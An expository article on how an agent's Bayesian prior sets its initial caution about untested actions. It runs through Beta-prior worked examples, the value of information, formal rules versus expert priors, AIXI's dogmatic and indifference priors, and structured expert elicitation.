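# How the prior in an agent's world model sets its initial caution

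## What a prior is and how it sets an agent's first decisions

In statistics and artificial intelligence, a prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to its hypotheses before it has any data. An agent is anything that chooses actions and observes what follows, such as a computer program, robot, animal or person. When an agent reasons by the rules of probability, its prior matters most at the start. A control program that has never opened a certain valve has to predict what will happen from its prior and whatever it has learned from similar valves. Depending on the prior, it may open the valve on the first day or leave it shut for years.

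Initial caution matters when a first attempt can do irreversible damage. AI safety researchers want capable programs to hold back from untested actions without becoming useless. Statisticians face a related problem when they estimate the rate of an accident that has not happened yet, and biologists see caution in animals that circle an unfamiliar object before touching it. In all these cases, initial caution is the amount of safe evidence an agent needs before it will take an untested action.

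### World models and Bayes' rule

A world model is a hypothesis about what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after each action. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines it as a function that takes the whole history so far and the next action, and gives a probability for every possible next observation and reward. The agent holds many such models at once. The prior is the set of starting weights w(ν), one for each model ν, which sum to one.

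As data arrive, the agent changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

new weight of ν ∝ w(ν) × (the probability, under ν, of everything the agent has observed, given its actions)

The agent then rescales the weights so that they again sum to one, and the result is the posterior. Suppose there are two models of the valve, one in which opening it is harmless and one in which opening it causes a leak one time in ten. Ten openings pass without a leak, which has probability 1 under the harmless model and about 0.35 under the leaky one. An agent that began with even odds now gives the leaky model 26 per cent, while an agent that began by giving it 99 per cent still gives it 97 per cent.

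Because the rule updates weights by multiplying them, a model that starts with zero weight stays at zero whatever happens. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses an agent's posterior to derive upper limits on the probability of harm, and these limits hold only if the true theory has some prior weight. The rule also shifts weight between two models only when they gave different probabilities to what the agent saw. If the valve stays shut, both valve models fit the record equally well and their relative odds stay the same.

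The agent chooses how to act by comparing policies, which are rules that specify an action after every possible history. It calculates the reward it expects from each policy under each world model, usually discounting later rewards, and averages the results across models by posterior weight. It then follows the policy with the highest average. That policy is the best for the agent's mixture of models but may still do poorly in the world the agent is in.

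### Three sources of caution

Averaging of this kind is an instance of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides the theory into a probability function, a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome, and a norm for combining the two. Any of the three can make an agent cautious. One person refuses a wild mushroom because she thinks it is probably poisonous. Another thinks it is almost certainly safe but refuses it because he dreads illness far more than he enjoys mushrooms. A third shares the second person's beliefs and tastes but gives bad possibilities more weight than their probability.

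Orthodox theory counts the third person as irrational, since it prescribes a plain probability-weighted average. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that she can be rational too. Suppose a stable job has utility 4, while a start-up has utility 1 with probability 0.2, utility 4 with probability 0.5, utility 6 with probability 0.29 and utility 7 with probability 0.01. The plain average for the start-up is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser takes it. Buchak's alternative builds up the start-up's value in steps: a sure 1, then 3 more with probability 0.8, then 2 more with probability 0.3, then 1 more with probability 0.01. A risk-avoidant person might weight each step by the square of its probability. The start-up then scores 3.10, which is below the stable job's 4, although neither the probabilities nor the utilities have changed. Conditional value at risk, the average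 outcome over a stated worst fraction of cases, is another rule that favours safety in this way.

Evidence directly changes only the agent's beliefs. A long run of safe outcomes lowers the probability the agent assigns to harm, but it doesn't change the size of the loss or the rule for weighing risks. An agent that faces a large loss or uses a risk-averse rule may still become less cautious as evidence comes in, but it needs a lower probability of harm before it acts.

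### A worked example

Suppose an action gains 1 unit if it is safe and loses 999 if it does harm, while refusing gains nothing. If θ is the probability of harm, the expected gain from acting is (1 − θ) − 999θ, or 1 − 1000θ. The agent does not know θ, but for a single decision only its average belief about θ matters. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore acts when its mean harm probability is below 0.001 and refuses when it is above. Bengio and colleagues envision a similar threshold for AI systems, with a guardrail that rejects an action when the estimated risk of harm is too high.

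The usual choice for beliefs about an unknown probability is a Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* that these parameters are sometimes called pseudo-counts, because Bayes' rule reduces to counting. Here, each harmful outcome adds one to a and each safe outcome adds one to b. The mean harm probability is a / (a + b), and n safe outcomes with no harmful ones lower it to a / (a + b + n).

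The uniform prior, Beta(1,1), treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n safe observations its mean is 1 / (n + 2), which reaches 0.001 at n = 998. The agent is indifferent at that point and acts after one more safe observation. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5,0.5), comes from a formal rule and puts more weight near 0 and 1. Its mean is 0.5 / (n + 1), which reaches 0.001 at n = 499. With Beta(1,9999), the mean is 0.0001 before any data, so the agent acts immediately.

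Statisticians have proposed both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior for a person who knows nothing about θ. Yet after 700 observations without harm, an agent with the Jeffreys prior acts and an agent with the uniform prior still refuses. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002), which deals with events that have not yet occurred in the data, warns that different "noninformative" priors can give conflicting advice. The factor of two would hardly matter with thousands of observations, but an agent deciding whether to try something new doesn't have that many.

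The three sources of caution can also substitute for one another. If the agent with the Jeffreys prior squares its probabilities as Buchak's risk-avoidant person does, its threshold drops from 0.001 to about 0.0005, and it first acts after 999 safe observations, the same number as the risk-neutral agent with the uniform prior. If it stays risk-neutral but the loss rises to 1,999, it first acts after 1,000 safe observations.

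### Why the spread matters as well as the mean

The uniform and Jeffreys priors both have a mean of one half, but they differ in weight, the sum a + b, which is 2 for the uniform prior and 1 for the Jeffreys. A larger weight concentrates a Beta prior's probability around its mean, so it takes more observations to move it. If the prior has mean m and weight s, the agent reaches indifference after s × (m / 0.001 − 1) safe observations. For any given mean above the 0.001 threshold, ten times the weight therefore makes caution last ten times as long.

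| Prior | Mean harm probability | Weight | Safe observations until indifference | Mean after one harmful outcome instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 499 | 0.75 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 998 | 0.67 |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.01 | 10 | 90 | 0.10 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.01 | 100 | 900 | 0.02 |
| Beta(10, 990) | 0.01 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.011 |
| Beta(1, 9999) | 0.0001 | 10,000 | none: acts at once | 0.0002 |

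Agents with the three priors that have a mean of 1 per cent all start with the same best estimate, but one stops being cautious after 90 safe observations and another after 9,000.

A prior's weight also slows the correction of overconfidence. Suppose an agent starts with Beta(1,9999) and the action does harm every time. After nine harmful outcomes, its mean is 10 / 10,009, still just under 0.001, so it acts a tenth time. It then stops, having lost 9,990 units.

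### An agent that refuses gathers no evidence

The figures in the table depend on the agent getting safe observations from somewhere. An agent that has the uniform prior and looks one step ahead never takes the action, so its counts stay at one and one. Somebody else has to supply the 998 observations, perhaps by sharing records of other people's attempts or by performing the action while the agent watches, if the agent trusts them. Without that help, an overly cautious agent may never get the data that would correct its prior, whereas an overconfident agent gets them by acting, though its mistakes can do harm.

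Russo and colleagues show the same effect in a setting without danger. They simulate an agent with three options that succeed 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, and start it with a uniform prior on each. If the agent happens to try the worst option twice and succeeds both times, an agent that always picks the option with the highest estimate may never try the other two. Its estimate for the worst option settles near 0.7, while its estimates for the untried options stay at 0.5.

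Animals may get stuck in this way too. In *Risking your Tail*, Shen and Dayan (2025) fitted a Bayesian model to 26 mice that could freely explore a new object in an arena with no predator. Nine of the mice never moved beyond short, wary visits. The model fitted their behaviour best with a high, inflexible prior expectation of danger and some aversion to risk. Such a mouse leaves before it can learn that longer visits are safe, and its estimate of the danger has barely changed after ten visits. Braver mice, which the model fitted with a lower, more flexible prior, stayed longer and soon had little fear of the object. These priors are inferred from behaviour because nobody can measure them directly.

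Designs for cautious AI agents therefore tend to include an outside source of evidence. Cohen and Hutter expect pessimism to discourage exploration, so their agent can hand a decision to a mentor, a person or trusted policy that picks the action for it. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) have mentors explore at random moments that grow rarer over time. The agent learns from what the mentors try, so it doesn't have to take the first risk itself.

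### Agents that count the value of information

An agent that looks more than one step ahead has a reason to try things that an agent looking only one step ahead would refuse. Besides its immediate outcome, a trial gives the agent knowledge that can improve its later decisions. Economists and decision theorists call that improvement the value of information.

A variant of the 999-loss example shows how large it can be. Suppose the agent is certain that the action either always does harm, with probability q, or never does, so one trial will show which is true. If the agent will have T occasions to act, trying once and continuing only if the action proves safe has an expected total of (1 − q)T − 999q, which is positive when q is below T / (T + 999). For one occasion, the limit is 0.001, as before. For a thousand occasions, it is slightly over one half, so an agent that thinks harm and safety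 are equally likely should try the action.

The uniform prior also has a mean of one half, but it gives only a one in a thousand chance that θ is below 0.001, where the action is worth repeating. The average gain in that range is half a unit, so even if a single trial revealed θ exactly, the knowledge would be worth 0.0005 units per later occasion. The trial itself has an expected loss of 499 units, so the agent would need about 998,000 later occasions to make up for it. Two agents with the same best estimate of θ can therefore differ by a factor of a thousand in how many later occasions they need to justify the first attempt.

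The general method treats the agent's knowledge as part of its situation. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe the Bayes-adaptive version, in which the agent does not know the transition probabilities and plans over pairs (s, φ). Here s is the physical state and φ is a table of counts, real and prior, of which state followed which action. The best attainable value satisfies

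V(s, φ) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a, φ) × V(s′, φ′) ]

where R is the immediate reward, γ discounts the future, p is the share of past counts in which s′ followed, and φ′ is the same table with one added for the new transition. Because φ′ appears on the right-hand side, the calculation includes what the agent will know after each step. A separate bonus for curiosity is unnecessary, and the agent explores only where it expects learning to pay, a point that *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also makes. Exact solutions are rarely practical: with |S| physical states, the number of reachable pairs can grow as |S| to the power t after t steps.

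When an agent chooses among independent options and discounts the future at a steady rate, it can choose optimally by giving each option a score, the Gittins index, and taking the option with the highest. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) applies this to a choice between "avoid", which has a sure payoff, and "experiment", which is uncertain. The agent experiments when the index exceeds the sure payoff. The index depends on the spread of the prior. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) cites a proof that, for a Beta prior with a fixed mean, the index falls as the weight rises, so a trial is worth more to an agent that knows less about the option.

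An agent that plans ahead still depends on its prior, because it uses that prior to compute the value of information. Ebtekar and Cohen note this about AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a prior over all computable environments. AIXI may stop exploring too early if it believes that exploring would lose too much reward. Its prior also determines whether it avoids traps, which are situations it cannot recover from.

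### Four views on where caution should come from

Designers can choose from many kinds of prior. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) lists uninformative priors, priors that encode optimism or pessimism about unknown states, and priors that represent the worst case an agent could face. There are four broad, competing views on how to choose, one of which relies on something outside the prior.

The formal view is that a general rule should fix the prior, so that initial caution does not depend on anyone's opinion. The human-knowledge view is that the prior should include what people already know about which actions are dangerous, because an agent that starts from ignorance has to relearn it through mistakes that harm someone. The worst-case view is that the agent should consider several plausible world models and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. The objective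 view is that beliefs should be as accurate as possible, and caution should come from how the agent values outcomes and weighs risks.

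## The view that a formal rule should fix the prior

Two agents with the same evidence and the same amount to lose can disagree about a risky action, as the agents with the uniform and Jeffreys priors did. The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought statistics should rule out such disagreements. He argues in *Prior Probabilities* (1968) that two people with the same relevant information should assign the same prior probabilities, so there ought to be rules for getting from information to a prior. On his account, a competent engineer's judgement of a machine is valuable because it rests on calculations of stress and wear, and an objective analysis should use those facts instead of the engineer's opinion.

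### Why a public rule appeals to statisticians

The statistician James Berger defends such rules on practical grounds. In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (2004), he concedes that no analysis is free of judgement, since the choice of statistical model usually affects the answer more than the prior does. A standard prior still removes one source of dispute. In a trial of a new drug, most of the scientists involved work for the company that makes it, and a regulator does not want the analysis to start from their opinions. In the version published in 2006, Berger urges statisticians to accept formal rules with confidence but to be warier of casual methods, such as adjusting a vague prior until the answer looks right.

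Getting priors from experts is also slow and unreliable. Berger worked on a model of vehicle fuel economy with about 3,000 unknown quantities, some of which had almost no data. For those, the team questioned engineers who knew statistics well. The engineers' first answers were far too confident, and the ranges that different engineers gave almost never overlapped. Berger (2006), in *Rejoinder*, adds that outsiders can check an analysis much faster if it uses a standard prior. A paper rarely has room to describe the long conversations that produced an expert's prior, so readers mostly have to trust it. Even Goldstein (2006), who argues for personal priors in *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics*, grants that the objective approach has practical advantages.

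Standard priors can also perform well. A psychiatrist asked Berger how to put a 95 per cent interval around the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease. That probability depends on how common the disease is, how often the test detects it and how often the test gives a false alarm, and all three rates are unknown. Berger gave each rate a Jeffreys prior, so x positive cases out of n give a Beta(x + 0.5, n − x + 0.5) posterior. The psychiatrist could then draw 10,000 sets of rates on a spreadsheet, calculate the probability of disease for each, and cut off the top and bottom 2.5 per cent. In simulations with 20 observations per rate, these intervals missed the true value 2.2 to 2.9 per cent of the time on each side, close to the intended 2.5. In one case, a standard non-Bayesian method missed 0.04 per cent of the time on one side and 4.4 per cent on the other.

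But that method had 20 observations of each rate and was used only to report what they showed. An agent facing an untested action has fewer observations, or none, and has to act on what it infers. Berger accepts that decision problems tend to need more subjective input than scientific inference does.

### Indifference and the Jeffreys prior

The oldest formal rule is the principle of indifference. If there are n possibilities and no reason to favour any of them, it assigns each a probability of 1/n. For a quantity that can take any value in a range, the usual extension is a constant density. Applied to an unknown probability of harm θ, this gives the uniform prior.

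But a density that is constant on one scale is usually not constant on another. If φ is a different way of measuring the same thing, the two densities are related by

p(θ) = p(φ) × |dφ/dθ|

and the last factor generally varies with θ. Suppose that harm occurs only when k independent safeguards all fail, each with the same unknown probability φ, so that θ = φᵏ. A designer who is indifferent about φ, instead of θ, ends up with a Beta(1/k, 1) prior on θ. In the 999-loss example, an agent whose designer was indifferent about θ first acts after 999 safe observations. If the designer was indifferent about φ, the agent first acts after 499 observations when there are two safeguards, and after 99 when there are ten. The principle gives no grounds for preferring one quantity to the other. Berger thinks this inconsistency rarely matters in practice, which is plausible when data are plentiful, but here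 it changes the length of the cautious period by a factor of up to ten.

Harold Jeffreys found a rule that gives the same answer on every scale. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how much an observation x can be expected to reveal about θ:

i(θ) = −E[ d² log p(x | θ) / dθ² ]

π(θ) ∝ √i(θ)

For a single trial that ends in either harm or safety, the Fisher information i(θ) is 1 / (θ(1 − θ)), and the rule gives the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. Switching from θ to φ multiplies the Fisher information by (dθ/dφ)² and its square root by |dθ/dφ|, the same factor that converts a density over θ into one over φ. Designers who start from θ and those who start from φ therefore arrive at the same prior, and their agents are equally cautious.

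The Jeffreys prior still depends on the plan for collecting data. If a designer plans to test until the first harmful outcome, instead of running a fixed number of tests, the Fisher information is 1 / (θ²(1 − θ)), and the prior puts so much weight near zero that its total is infinite. The posterior's total is also infinite while every test has been safe, so the agent cannot compute a mean harm probability until it observes a harmful outcome. Berger acknowledges that objective priors can depend on the sampling plan, accepts this as a drawback of objectivity, and reports that the effect on answers is usually tiny. The effect is large here because the data contain no harmful outcomes, as is normal for an agent that has not yet tried something.

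### Maximum entropy and reference priors

The rule that Jaynes favoured, maximum entropy, can make use of some prior knowledge. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and is largest when they are all equal. The rule is to pick the probabilities with the highest entropy among those that fit what is known. If the only known fact is the average of some quantity f, the solution has the form

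pᵢ = exp(λfᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λfⱼ)

where λ takes whatever value makes the average come out right.

Suppose each use of a machine causes no damage, minor damage (1 unit) or severe damage (2 units), and its records give only the average, 0.1 units per use. Maximum entropy then assigns probabilities of 90.8, 8.4 and 0.8 per cent to the three outcomes. But the same records would fit a machine that never does minor damage and does severe damage 5 per cent of the time. An agent using that machine with the maximum-entropy prior would initially estimate the chance of severe damage at less than a sixth of the true figure. The rule assumes nothing beyond the known average, but the resulting prior can be reassuring or alarming depending on which average was recorded.

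Maximum entropy also needs information precise enough to test a proposed prior against. Jaynes gives the example of Jones being very pleased at the suggestion that a quantity might be greater than 100, which is too vague for such a test. Many human warnings about danger are similarly vague.

On a continuous scale, maximum entropy again depends on the choice of parameter, as Jaynes admits. He proposes finding changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one and requiring the prior to keep its form under them. For instance, if a person knows nothing about the size of a duration θ, the choice of seconds or hours as the unit should not matter, which gives a prior density proportional to 1/θ. Jaynes nevertheless calls the general problem of turning information into a unique prior "the as yet unfinished half of probability theory" in *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), a chapter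 from his textbook.

Berger prefers reference priors, which José Bernardo introduced in 1979. These aim to leave as much as possible for the data to teach. The information to be expected from k observations is

Iₖ(π) = E[ D(posterior, prior) ]

where D measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, and the average runs over the data that might appear. *Reference priors for high energy physics* (2010) explains the next step: unlimited data would reveal θ exactly, so the limit of Iₖ as k grows measures the information that is missing at the start. A reference prior maximises this missing information. Because the limit is usually infinite, Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors*, compare priors by the difference between their values of Iₖ as k grows. Their reference priors do not depend on the choice of scale, and for a single unknown quantity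 under standard conditions they coincide with the Jeffreys prior. When there are several unknowns, the reference prior can depend on which one the analyst wants to learn about.

None of these formulas includes how much harm a mistake would do. A defender can reply that the harm belongs in the utility function, where the agent does take it into account. Still, a prior that lets data dominate quickly is better suited to a scientific report than to an agent's first encounter with danger.

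### The universal prior and AIXI

The rules so far all start from a statistical model with a few unknown quantities, which an agent facing an unfamiliar world does not have. Ray Solomonoff's answer was a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis and more to the simpler ones. For an agent, the hypotheses are environments, and the weight of environment ν is

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

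where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Adding up the predictions of all environments in proportion to their weights gives the universal mixture ξ.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the agent that maximises expected discounted reward under ξ. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as an ideal of general intelligence. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes it as nearly parameter-free. It is the most ambitious form of the formal view, because it seems to leave the designer nothing to decide. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that treat themselves as part of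 the world they predict, and these agents also start from a prior that favours simple worlds.

The designer still has to choose a programming language in which to measure program length (formally, a universal Turing machine, which can run any program). This choice hardly matters for prediction. If a translator from one language to another takes c bits, every program in the first language has an equivalent in the second that is at most c bits longer, so switching to the second language reduces a hypothesis's weight by at most a factor of 2ᶜ. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the number of mistakes in predicting a computable sequence of bits is at most a fixed multiple of the length of its shortest program. Changing the language therefore adds at most a constant number of mistakes, however long the sequence.

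A sequence predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, and that bit counts against every hypothesis that got it wrong. But an agent that refuses an action gathers no evidence about it. If the programming language used to set the prior happens to give a short program to a world where some harmless action is disastrous, the agent may avoid that action for good.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter prove this. For any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", they construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows π. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does a policy's value, which is its expected discounted reward.

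The construction adds one hostile environment, ν, to an ordinary universal mixture ξ. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the same probabilities as ξ. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 for ever. For a small number ε, the new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The mixture ξ′ is still universal, because it includes ξ, which gives every computable environment some weight. Its weights add up to less than one, which the theory allows. As shares of the total, the hostile environment ν has 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, these shares are 99.01 per cent and 0.99 per cent.

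Now let the agent follow π through some history h. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of ν by ν(h) and the weight of ξ by ξ(h). The two environments match for as long as the agent obeys, so ν(h) = ξ(h), and

posterior share of ν = ½ν(h) / [½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)] = 1/(1 + ε)

The history cancels out. After a million steps of obedience, the agent still gives the hostile environment 99.01 per cent.

At each step the agent compares obeying with deviating. Obeying π has the same value under ν as under ξ, so its value under the mixture is simply the value that ξ assigns to it. Deviating earns nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise:

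value of deviating ≤ 1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε) < ε

With ε = 0.01, deviating is worth at most 0.0099, so the agent obeys the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It therefore obeys even if the policy earns only 0.02 and, under ξ, another action is certain to bring the maximum reward of 1 forever.

Since π can be any computable policy, a dogmatic prior can make an agent reckless as well as timid. If π is "do nothing", the agent never tries anything, but if π is "press every button in sight", it presses them all because it expects a bad outcome if it stops. It follows as a corollary that for any computable policy and any ε above zero, some universal prior makes AIXI earn within ε of what the policy would earn, in every environment. The agent only has to imitate the policy for a limited number of steps, because discounting makes later rewards almost worthless.

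A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than guessing. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets every third bit right averages one third. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that policy does no better, although tossing a coin would average one half. The proof also applies to other Bayesian agents with hypotheses about how the world reacts to them, provided that the designer can set the weights freely. An agent that maximizes only the next reward is an exception, because later punishment doesn't affect its choices, and it learns to predict correctly in this task. Agents also avoid the problem if every environment they consider lets them get from any state to any other and their planning horizon grows without limit.

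Leike and Hutter's indifference prior applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and, in the simplest case, two possible actions. In the language they construct, every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step, and a 1 switches the agent's action at that step to the other action. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so whichever action the agent chooses, it expects the world to receive either one with equal probability. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and the agent's caution depends entirely on how its designer breaks ties.

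### Missing probability as a chance of death

In a universal mixture, the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output and no algorithm can identify and remove all of them. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step, since an agent that receives no further observation takes no further action. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0. This zero arises because the missing observations contribute nothing to the expected reward, so no designer has to write it into the program.

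Caution therefore depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, although adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's preferences. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, death is the best outcome, and the same agent seeks it.

In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a small shift in the rewards changes the agent's choice. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t are weighted by 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1 and always choosing action 2 has a value of two thirds, so the agent chooses the safe action 1. Subtracting 0.75 from both rewards leaves them positive but changes the values to 0.25 and about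 0.42, so the agent chooses the dangerous action 2.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They suggest treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of spreading it over possible continuations and, if pessimistic, values a policy by the least favourable one. When rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 for ever, so pessimism gives the same values as the death interpretation. In the example above, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the two interpretations differ there. A third option, normalisation, ignores hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and rescales the rest to add up to one. The three treatments give different values to the perilous action, but all give a value of 1 to always choosing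 action 1.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always choosing action 2 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 from then on | 0.67 | Action 1 |
| Ignorance, with the worst continuation paying 1 per step | 1.33 | Action 2 |
| Normalisation | 2.00 | Action 2 |

If ignorance is treated pessimistically, adding a constant to all rewards no longer changes the choice, but the designer has to decide what the lowest possible reward is. If the scale included 0, the middle value would fall to 0.67 and the agent would choose action 1. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and they leave open whether some form of normalisation has a better philosophical basis.

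An agent can observe that it has survived but never that it has died, and this skews its estimate of its own risk of death. If a world carries a 10 per cent risk of death at each step, surviving 20 steps cuts the odds the agent gives that world, relative to an otherwise identical safe one, to 12 per cent of their starting value. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on its actual path goes to zero even when the true risk does not. But an action it has never taken may still look deadly. In their example, AIXI never jumps off a cliff, so it never gains any evidence about whether jumping would kill it. AIXI can thus end up not cautious enough about a risk it runs repeatedly, while staying as cautious about an untried action as the prior made it.

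### Natural languages and added exploration

Defenders of the universal prior can answer that nobody would choose a dogmatic language, and that Leike and Hutter have shown only that bad priors exist. The indifference prior does look contrived, since it has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime and stops working if that lifetime grows. But a rule that excludes such cases would have to define what makes a language natural. Markus Müller tried to do this in 2010 by looking for a stable distribution over universal machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

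Another proposal is to accept only languages with short translators to and from a standard one. Leike and Hutter observe that this moves the problem to the choice of standard. It also offers limited protection. Translating from the ordinary language into the dogmatic one takes at most about log₂(1/ε) bits, or 7 bits when ε = 0.01. The translator in the other direction must include a description of the policy, so limiting its length would exclude elaborate dogmas, but "do nothing" has a very short description and would be much harder to exclude.

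A different reply keeps the prior but changes how the agent acts on it. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the value this method achieves converges to the best policy's value if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. With the dogmatic prior at ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred would be an environment other than the hostile one. The agent might then deviate, and a single non-zero reward afterwards would rule out the hostile environment, although in a world with traps the deviation could also have irreversible consequences.

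Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds separate periods of exploration to a Bayesian agent. On average over time, its performance approaches the best possible whatever the programming language, but it has to take some actions it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous. Its willingness to try something new depends less on the prior than on the rule for when to explore, which a designer also has to choose.

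## The view that the prior should carry human knowledge

Formal rules for choosing a prior leave out most of what people already know. An engineer who has run chemical plants for twenty years knows which kinds of valve are dangerous, while an agent that starts from the uniform prior has to learn this. Subjectivists, who treat a probability as a statement of what somebody believes, think the agent should start with the engineer's knowledge.

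### A prior that someone can defend

Goldstein (2006), in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, argues that the subjectivist approach is the only feasible one for many important practical problems. For these problems, he expects the analyst to justify every judgement behind the prior and the statistical model, represent differences between experts, and check how much those differences affect the conclusions. For minor problems, or when time is short, he accepts a neutral prior as a convenience.

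Goldstein objects to calling that convenience "objective", because people take the word to mean that any reasonable person would have to accept the result. That is true only when there are enough data to overwhelm every reasonable prior. With fewer data, a default prior has no special authority. He prefers the name "formal Bayes", since the analyst chose the prior for a mathematical property and not as a judgement about the subject.

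A default prior can also hide strong assumptions. The uniform prior, for example, gives odds of 999 to 1 that an untested action does harm more than once in a thousand tries. An engineer who stated those odds would have to defend them, but a designer who uses the uniform prior out of habit may never notice the assumption. Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, concludes that all Bayesian work is inherently subjective. But the subjective and objective camps are closer than their names suggest. Kadane (2006), in *Is “Objective Bayesian Analysis” objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, points out that Berger, the leading defender of formal priors, calls subjective analysis "indispensable".

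Goldstein also objects that a default prior wastes data on relearning what people have already discovered. He imagines a new drug that a careful analyst considers very dangerous because very similar drugs had bad effects. The drug nevertheless passes a test that ignores those earlier drugs. He doubts that a regulator who had seen the careful analysis would license the drug on the grounds that the mistake would average out over unrelated decisions.

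### How to question experts

Goldstein warns against treating a prior as data that an analyst can collect just by asking an expert. Elicitation, or turning an expert's knowledge into probabilities, takes as much care as building a scientific model. The 2019 article *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* accepts that judgement is subjective but similarly recommends making it as scientifically as possible.

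One well-known protocol is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Its main idea is to treat each expert as a statistical hypothesis and test it (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019). The analyst mixes the questions of interest with calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a low value, a median and a high value, with a 5 per cent chance that the truth lies below the low value and a 5 per cent chance that it lies above the high one.

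These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities p of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i, the mismatch is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

For a well-calibrated expert and n questions, 2nI roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one observed.

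With 20 calibration questions, a perfect result is 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four intervals. An expert with 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62, while an expert with 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores 0.006. The analyst multiplies each score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so that experts don't gain by giving uselessly wide ranges. The analyst then uses the products as weights to average the experts' distributions on the real questions. If these two experts are equally informative, the first gets about a hundred times the weight of the second.

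Testing experts' estimates matters because experts can be overconfident. In a reliability assessment for the Australian Department of Defence, the average expert's 90 per cent intervals contained the true value only 36 per cent of the time. Calibration improved when the experts discussed and revised their answers, and when the analysts averaged the revised answers with equal weights. Weighting by performance then made the estimates more precise. Cooke and colleagues compare ways of getting a single prediction from a panel of experts. Compared with averaging the experts' medians, taking the median of their equally weighted distributions improved predictions by 29 per cent, and weighting by performance improved them by 43 per cent.

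Scientists have also used this kind of elicitation when waiting for more data was dangerous. *Structured elicitation of expert judgement for probabilistic hazard and risk assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes how a performance-based procedure helped manage hazards and risks during the volcanic crisis on Montserrat.

Calibration is much harder to measure for rare events. Suppose an expert gives each of 20 possible accidents a probability of 1 in 1,000, and none of them happens. That result has a probability of 98 per cent if the expert is right and 82 per cent if the true figure is 1 in 100, so it barely distinguishes the two. About 330 such forecasts, all without an accident, would be needed to favour the expert's figure by 20 to 1. A good score on ordinary engineering quantities is therefore only indirect evidence that an expert can judge the small probabilities that an agent's first decisions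 often depend on.

### What to do when experts disagree or are too confident

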